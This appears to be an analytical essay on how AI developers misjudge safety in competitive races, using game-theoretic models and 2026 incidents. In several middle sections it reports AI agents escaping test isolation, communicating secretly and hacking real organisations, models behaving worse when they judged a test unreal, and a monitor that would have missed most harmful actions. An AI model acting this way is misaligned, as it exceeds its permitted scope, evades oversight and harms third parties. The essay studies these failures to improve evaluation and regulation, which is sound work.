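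Evaluation awareness can also make a model look more dangerous in tests than it is, if the model behaves worse when it thinks nothing is real. When Anthropic recreated one of its 2026 security incidents in a simulation, two of its newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had stated that the environment was fake. The bias from evaluation awareness can therefore go in either direction, and it may differ from one developer's models to another's.

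Choosing or training a model by its test results adds another bias. Suppose a developer trains ten equally safe versions of a model, tests each one with some random error and releases the version with the best safety score. On average, that score will overstate the version's safety by about 1.5 standard deviations of the test error. The developer can remove this bias by testing the chosen version again. Retesting doesn't help if the developer trained the model to score well on a flawed measure, because the model will score well on it again. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) similarly warns that optimising for reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures could create a false sense of security.

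People who judge safety may also want a particular answer. Bova and colleagues list motivated reasoning among the obstacles to good testing. Under a tight deadline, a company may dismiss early warnings as false alarms and then spend its effort justifying that decision. Competition puts all developers under similar pressure, so they may err in the same direction even if they use different tests.

Developers can overestimate how safe a system is without ignoring the evidence, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The company trained two versions, one with an early set of training environments meant to teach the model appropriate boundaries, such as accepting that a task is impossible, and one without them. The version without them did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable,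 and Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks that leaving out the environments was a mistake.

Suppose a company compares two versions of a system using safety tests that are noisy but unbiased, and always picks the more usable version unless the other scores at least two standard deviations better. If the more usable version is actually one standard deviation less safe, the company will still pick it 84% of the time. Its choices are biased towards less safe systems because it treats an unclear result as permission to go ahead.

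A developer can also end up with a less safe system by underrating a safety technique. In this case, Anthropic underrated the environments because it had little evidence that they would help and some weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It later compared the released model with a version trained on more environments of this kind. On a ten-point scale of how far a model reasons its way to convenient conclusions, where 1 is best, the released model averaged about 4.1 and the other version about 2.8.

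### When the theory behind an estimate is wrong

An estimate can also be wrong because the theory behind it leaves something out. The designers of Castle Bravo, the 1954 American hydrogen bomb test that Polborn mentions, expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got about 15 because they had treated lithium-7 as nearly inert. A more careful calculation, even by a second team, wouldn't have helped if it also left out the lithium-7 reaction.

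The wartime physicists who concluded that a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere were right, but their calculation relied on their having understood all the important reactions. Suppose a similar calculation puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million, but there is one chance in 1,000 that the physicists have overlooked something important, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the calculation is wrong. An AI developer that reported only the result of such a calculation would understate the risk by a factor of about 11.

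Neither example shows how often such mistakes happen or whether they usually overstate or understate safety. People remember Castle Bravo because the error was large and dangerous, and a bomb weaker than expected would be less famous.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to the company's report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

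Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and that agents had reached the internet. The leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant these findings were. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its tests, but by 8 July the agents were communicating again. On 20 July, about eight weeks after the first observation, OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its agents.

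The company already had evidence that its isolation was failing, but that evidence didn't change the beliefs of the people who decided whether to continue, so better tests alone wouldn't have prevented this mistake. Bova and colleagues allow for this problem, noting that some obstacles leave the estimate intact but stop the relevant people from acting on it. In a race model, what matters is the estimate that guides the developer's choice, which can be much more optimistic than the most accurate estimate in the company.

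The outside investigation also had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable when analysing the transcripts, and let OpenAI remove non-public information. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in the report suggests they are wrong. But an evaluator that depends on a company's cooperation has some reason to be gentle, even if the company doesn't pay it.

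The attack led Anthropic to review its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were supposed to be working in a simulation, but neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew that a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet. By the time of publication, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

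Anthropic found these events in only 6 of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. If each run had carried the same independent risk, a sample of 5,000 runs would have had an 81% chance of containing no such case. But small samples don't seem to be the main reason Anthropic failed to foresee the behaviour. When Anthropic later built a simulated test around one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. A handful of runs would have revealed the problem if anyone had thought of that test earlier.

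Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. It wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn" it that misalignment this severe was present. The old tests were biased because they missed this type of situation, and running more of them would have increased confidence in the wrong answer. The automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise, so the 82% figure isn't an estimate of how Mythos 5 behaves in ordinary use.

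Anthropic's first account of the incidents was also too favourable. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September, it said it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that nothing was real, and that some of the models were reckless.

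The company also found a fourth incident, from January, which its first review had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. If every incident in a first count is genuine, the count can be too low but not too high, so any error overstates safety, as the estimate in Bova and colleagues' model does.

Some safeguards would have worked much better than others. One of Anthropic's monitors would have flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 incident, but the classifiers that screen for hacking in a related public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three of the original incidents. Anthropic had switched such safeguards off for the tests, and OpenAI had also reduced its own. The incidents are therefore much stronger evidence that the companies overestimated how well they had contained their tests than that they overestimated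 the safety of their products.

Developers' errors may also be correlated. Both companies relied on isolation that failed, and all four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests from the same outside partner. If several developers use that partner, a single misconfiguration could mislead them all. But the isolation failed in different ways, as OpenAI's agents broke through it, while Anthropic's models used a connection that was open by mistake.

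### Evidence that some fears are too high

Developers can also overestimate the danger. AI models outperform experts on some biology benchmarks, so companies and governments worry that the models could help amateurs make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the models help in a real laboratory.

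One study randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference wasn't statistically significant.

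Anyone judging by the benchmarks alone would probably have expected a larger effect. During the trial, people with AI came to think that it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

So few people finished the core tasks that the main result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or raising it more than two and a half times. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on beginners, but not against a modest one. It didn't test people who already had laboratory skills.

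Good evidence also arrives slowly. The trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out almost six months later. A developer that waited for such trials would always be judging its current models by the performance of older ones. If models are becoming more capable, the developer would underestimate the danger, even if the trials themselves were unbiased.

Developers sometimes take precautions against dangers they think are unlikely. Suppose a company applies strict safeguards whenever it sees at least a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. If its estimates are accurate, most of the models just above that threshold will turn out not to have the ability. An observer who treated each precaution as a prediction would wrongly conclude that the company was exaggerating the danger, when it had only decided that failing to safeguard a dangerous model was worse than restricting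 a harmless one.

### Why known mistakes don't reveal the average

The 2026 incidents show that developers can seriously overestimate safety, but counting incidents is a poor way to find out whether they usually do, because it misses the cases where developers underestimate safety. Those cases lead only to delays or unnecessary restrictions that few people hear about.

Suppose developers release 100 systems and estimate that each has a 5% chance of causing a serious incident, but half the systems carry a 1% risk and half carry a 9% risk. The expected number of incidents is five, as the developers' estimates imply, so the estimates aren't biased on average. Yet 90% of the expected incidents come from systems whose risk the developers underestimated. An investigator who studied only the incidents would conclude that the developers were overconfident.

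Measuring an average bias would require comparing developers' advance estimates with the outcome for every system, including those that caused no trouble. No such comparison seems to have been published for AI developers. For serious failures, it would also take a very long time. If developers put the risk of each release at 1% and it is really 2%, an 80% chance of detecting the error would require about 900 releases, with the chance of a false alarm kept near 5%. In the race model where performance has a price, overestimating safety by only 29% was enough to make a technique backfire.

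Developers could check their estimates of smaller failures much sooner, because people use AI models so often. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes that developers simulate real use before release, estimate how often a model will misbehave, and then compare that estimate with how often users encounter misbehavior. A record of these comparisons would show whether a company tends to overestimate or underestimate misbehavior. If several companies published their records, readers could also see whether the companies tend to be wrong about the same things.

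The method is hardest to apply when models use tools, because the simulation may have to reproduce other computer systems that change as the model acts on them. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened under these conditions. A company could therefore have an excellent record of predicting how its models behave in conversation and still be badly wrong about what they do when they can act on other people's computers.

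## Correcting beliefs or changing incentives

Telling developers how dangerous their systems really are can make an AI race safer, and so can reducing the rewards for recklessness. How much each remedy helps depends on what is causing the danger. In the race where performance costs 0.1 per unit and a safe loss is worth half as much as a safe win, the risk of catastrophe is 23.0% when a technique has doubled true safety but both developers think it has quadrupled it. If both learn the truth, the risk falls to 15.6%. The remaining risk is all due to competition, because performance in this model only determines who wins, and two developers choosing together would want almost none of it. If they stay mistaken but losing becomes half as bad, the risk falls to 12.6%. Making both changes lowers it to 8.3%.

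In other settings, a correction can have a much larger effect or none at all. In the earlier example of two developers who trusted each other to wait, mistaking a 12% risk for 8% was enough to start the race. Learning the true figure before either started building would let them go on waiting. Once one of them is building, the other does better by joining in, even if it knows the true risk. A correction also has no effect if the developers are at a performance limit and would still want to be there with accurate beliefs.

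### Publicising a weak technique

A commenter on Trammell's post about risk compensation argued that if people think a project has reduced risk by far more than it really has, it's worth telling them, because otherwise the project has done harm. The commenter compared this to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates what it does for the environment, but was talking about particular projects, not AI safety work in general. Trammell wasn't sure that safety work so far had achieved little, but agreed that it would be worth pointing out if risk compensation had cancelled its benefits.

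The race model supports the rule. In the example above, the technique lowers the risk by only 2.6 percentage points if everyone judges it correctly, while exposing the overestimate lowers it by 7.4 points. In general, exposing the overestimate lowers the risk more than a correctly judged technique does exactly when the overrated technique has made the risk higher than it would be with no technique. This is because both changes end at the same risk, the one developers run when they judge the technique correctly, so the change that starts from the higher risk produces the larger drop. If the overestimate is smaller, the technique still lowers the risk, and correcting the overestimate lowers it further.

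A correction only works if developers believe it. A company that says its rival's safety technique is weak has an obvious interest in slowing the rival down. The technique's inventors would be more credible, since they would be arguing against their own work, but they have little reason to do so. A developer that has already planned a more powerful system around the technique will look hard for faults in any evidence that it doesn't work.

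Convincing only some developers reduces risk less than convincing all of them. In the earlier race with free performance, when two developers overrate safety by a factor of two, correcting one achieves only about half of the possible reduction in risk. The corrected developer's true expected payoff rises from 0.18 to 0.23, but its unconvinced rival's rises more, to 0.26. In Polborn's race, where the danger depends only on the most extreme system, convincing one of the two developers does not reduce the danger.

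An accurate correction can also raise risk by speeding up the race. If a technique doubles safety and nobody notices, the risk in the race with a price on performance is 9.6%. If an evaluator then proves that the technique works, the risk rises to 15.6%. Withholding good results won't reliably prevent this, because developers who know that an evaluator publishes only bad news will treat its silence as good news. The case for correcting beliefs therefore depends on developers being too optimistic on average, which the evidence suggests but doesn't establish. The case is easier to make for a particular technique with a known gap between its reputation and its results.

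### When an outside evaluation helps

An outside evaluator can show that a developer has overestimated its system's safety, and it lacks a rival's motive to do so. Its value depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the developer. Suppose a developer's tests miss a dangerous flaw 20% of the time. If an evaluator's tests also miss it 20% of the time, but for unrelated reasons, both miss it only 4% of the time. If the evaluator just reruns the developer's tests, the flaw is still missed 20% of the time, but the repeated result makes everyone more confident that the system is safe.

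When several companies could each release a dangerous system, independent evaluation errors can make it more likely that at least one does, as with the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five companies each have a system with a dangerous flaw and rely entirely on evaluators that miss it 20% of the time. If the five evaluators err independently, at least one flawed system gets through 67% of the time, but all five almost never do. If the companies share one evaluator whose test either catches all five flaws or misses them all, all five systems get through 20% of the time and none do otherwise. A common evaluator is therefore safer if a single dangerous release is enough for disaster, but worse if society could cope with one failure but not with five at once. It can also give every developer in a race the same false estimate of safety.

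A company's rivals also need to see the results, because an evaluator that reports privately can correct one company while the others go on overrating the technique. Readers need to know what the evaluator didn't check, because an evaluation is itself a safety technique that people can overrate. If an evaluator looked at one training run and the public concludes that it approved the company's whole operation, the evaluation can cause the overconfidence it was meant to prevent.

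Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders also have to examine models earlier in development. Until recently, they often tested only a model's final version, shortly before release. According to Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. Some of the worst dangers may appear while a company is using a model internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

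### The embedded evaluators of 2026

After that incident, on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. The pledge of outside audits in the White House Accord came later that month.

The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic would pay for Accenture's work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator with such ties may have good tests but still want a reassuring answer, as the developer does.

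The next appointment was more independent. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, that it had begun giving a team from the nonprofit METR access like an employee's. Under the terms described in Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, six METR employees have a desk, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legal advice or, in general, the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to black out passages in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

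OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour, which could show whether OpenAI overrates those tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that this work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it may do less to correct rivals' beliefs.

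Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether it would show in the models' reasoning. Apollo has the right to explain publicly what limited its work, which should make readers less likely to overrate its reports.

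Critics said that OpenAI's programme fell short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

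The restrictions matter because the people in charge at OpenAI missed the significance of what one of its teams had seen before the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator who could read internal messages and talk freely to staff might have pointed it out, but one who sees only selected data and approved employees is more likely to overlook the same things the company does.

Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this.

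OpenAI also has some control over what Apollo can report. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be left out, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms don't provide the employee-like access Altman had promised.

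These announcements describe access and plans, so they aren't evidence of whether evaluators have changed any company's estimate of danger. METR now works inside both companies, which could help it compare them but could also lead it to overlook the same problem at both. A company can also accept every finding and still decide to race. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if they have little influence on development decisions.

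### What rivals know about each other's progress

An evaluator's report can also reveal how far a company has got, which affects the race differently. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend Armstrong and colleagues' model to study this. The rivals are now two states, and the better performer doesn't always win. If k is a state's performance, which is again its capability minus its level of safety, the first state wins with probability

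e^(m·k1) / (e^(m·k1) + e^(m·k2))

The number m is the *decisiveness* of the race. At m = 1, a lead of 0.1 in performance gives a state a 52% chance of winning. At m = 6, the same lead gives it a 65% chance. In the limit of infinite m, the better performer always wins, and this is the only case Armstrong and colleagues studied.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the same three situations as the earlier paper, in which states know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. The race is always at least as safe when states know nobody's capability as when each knows only its own. But complete ignorance is not a realistic option, since most states have some idea of their own capability.

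Making capabilities public has two opposing effects. States that find they are far apart compete less, because the laggard has little hope of catching up and the leader has room to be careful. States that find they are close cut safety sharply to get ahead. In most races the first effect is larger, so public information is safer than private information. In highly decisive races between bitter rivals, the second effect is larger and private information is safer. In one case the paper plots, with enmity at 0.9, the safer option switches at about m = 6.

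Making capabilities public can raise the risk considerably. In a perfectly decisive race at full enmity, with capability ranging from 0 to 2, the formulas give a risk of 33% if each state knows only its own capability and 42% if both capabilities are public. But at an enmity of 0.5, with capability ranging from 0 to 1, public information lowers the risk from 56% to 42%, even in a perfectly decisive race.

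In the 1950s, the Soviet Union kept its missile numbers secret while its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about production, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this belief pushed the United States into a risky build-up. By 1961, when the United States learned of its mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Public information can also speed up a race. The launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States, close behind, hurried to catch up.

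None of this shows whether publishing information about *safety* is safer, because here, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, nobody can be wrong about their own safety. Information about capability matters because a state learns from it where it stands relative to its rival, and the same fact can calm one pair of states and alarm another. If both states learn that a shared safety technique is weaker than they thought, their relative positions stay the same, but both now know that each further step adds more danger than they expected. That gives both a reason to slow down, whether they are close or far apart. News that the technique is stronger has the reverse effect.

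An evaluator's report may reveal both safety problems and a company's progress. Every company can take a model's escape from its test environment as a warning about weak containment, but rivals can also use it to judge how capable the model is. In a close and decisive race, there is some reason to publish the safety findings in full and redact details that reveal a company's progress. Anthropic's reluctance to disclose computing power and training details is partly commercial, but it may also help in such a race by concealing the company's progress from rivals.

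### Taxes and testing for developers who disagree with the regulator

A regulator can try to make an optimistic developer's beliefs matter less instead of trying to change them. Guerreiro and colleagues find that the tax economists usually recommend, based on the harm an activity does to others, works poorly when a developer is more optimistic than the regulator and the regulator can't observe the developer's beliefs. In their model, a single developer can release a system to everyone at once or try it on a limited number of people first, and it bears only a small part of any harm to the public.

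Suppose that releasing a system would be worth 100 to the developer, but the system has a 15% chance of doing 1,000 worth of damage to others. The expected damage is 150, so the developer shouldn't release it. If the developer knows the true risk, making it liable for the damage is enough to prevent the release. But a developer that puts the risk at 5% expects to pay only 50 and releases the system. A regulator could triple the damages, which would stop this developer, but would also stop one that correctly estimates a 5% risk and whose system is worth releasing. A developer that thinks an accident is impossible expects to pay nothing, however large the multiple.

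A charge before release doesn't depend on an accident happening, so it can stop even this developer. The regulator still needs to know the developer's beliefs to set the charge exactly right, because an optimist underestimates the harm it will suffer itself and so has to be charged more. If the regulator asks, the developer has a reason to feign pessimism to get a lower charge.

In the model, taxes work at the final stage, where the regulator can tax away all the revenue from a harmful system and every developer will withdraw it. They fail at the trial stage, where a single tax rate has to suit developers with different beliefs. The more optimistic developers then try their systems on too many people, and the less optimistic ones on too few.

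Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator limit the size of the trial and decide on full release after seeing the results. In their model, this achieves the best outcome without anyone needing to know what the developer believes. It works because they assume every developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator, and so will run the largest trial the regulator allows. They see the restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a voluntary version of such a trial.

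In a 2023 version of the paper, Guerreiro and colleagues recommended a different mix. They found that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval was enough alone, but that mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome if tests were cheap. Testing can make liability more effective by changing the developer's estimate of the risk. If a trial raises the optimistic developer's estimate from 5% to 12%, the developer expects to pay 120 in damages and withholds the system. If the developer dismisses the results, liability deters it no more than before, and only the regulator's veto stops the release.

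Trials work only if they reveal the danger at a small scale and the developer can withdraw the system afterwards. If release is irreversible, the model's regulator simply permits or forbids it. Some AI dangers may appear only at high levels of capability or wide deployment, and the incidents of 2026 happened during tests. The model also measures the best outcome by the regulator's beliefs, which could be wrong in the same way as the developer's. The developer in the model has no rivals, so the model doesn't show what happens when a competitor in another country faces no such rules.

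### Liability and caps in a race

In the race model, false beliefs affect these rules very differently. The table uses a true safety of 2 and keeps the other settings from the first example. A developer whose system causes a catastrophe pays a fine equal to the value of a safe win. The cap holds performance at about 0.20, the level the developers chose before the technique arrived.

| Rule | Risk if developers judge safety correctly | Risk if they overrate it by a factor of two | Risk under total confidence |
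|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 23.0% | 46.5% |
| Losing becomes half as bad | 8.3% | 12.6% | 26.8% |
| Fine for a catastrophe | 8.1% | 13.8% | 46.5% |
| Cap on performance | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |

The fine nearly halves the risk from developers with correct beliefs, but it has no effect on those who are certain their systems are safe, because they never expect to pay it, and they are the ones who most need deterring. The effect of liability also depends on beliefs in Tan's model, where it makes players wait longer but gives their beliefs more influence over when they deploy. Making losing less painful still reduces the risk when developers are totally confident, because they have less reason to push hard when less depends on winning.

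A company also can't pay a fine larger than what it owns, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be nobody left to collect. Guerreiro and colleagues find that if damages can't exceed a developer's revenue, liability is not enough even when everyone agrees about the risk, while trials and approval still work. They mention compulsory insurance as one alternative. An insurer charges its premium in advance and bases it on its own estimate of the risk, so even a developer that thinks an accident is impossible has to pay. This helps only if the insurer's estimate is better than the developer's. Some major insurers have tried to exclude AI from their corporate policies.

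The cap gives the same risk in every column because all three kinds of developer would like to exceed it, and nobody has to convince them that they are wrong. It matters that the cap limits performance rather than estimated risk. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project that includes a monthly risk ceiling, and applying such a ceiling requires estimating the risk. If a rule limits the risk of catastrophe to 10% and everyone thinks safety is twice its true value, the rule allows systems with a true risk of 19%.

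Even a cap on performance depends on the beliefs of whoever sets it. Suppose a regulator also thinks the technique has quadrupled safety, so it raises the cap from 0.20 to 0.80. The developers want to go only to 0.52, so the cap no longer restrains them and the risk is back at 23.0%. The regulator might share the developers' mistake because it would see the same test results and hear them argue sincerely for the higher cap. It could guard against this by raising the cap only after independent evidence that the technique works at the higher level of performance, but this would sometimes hold back safe systems.
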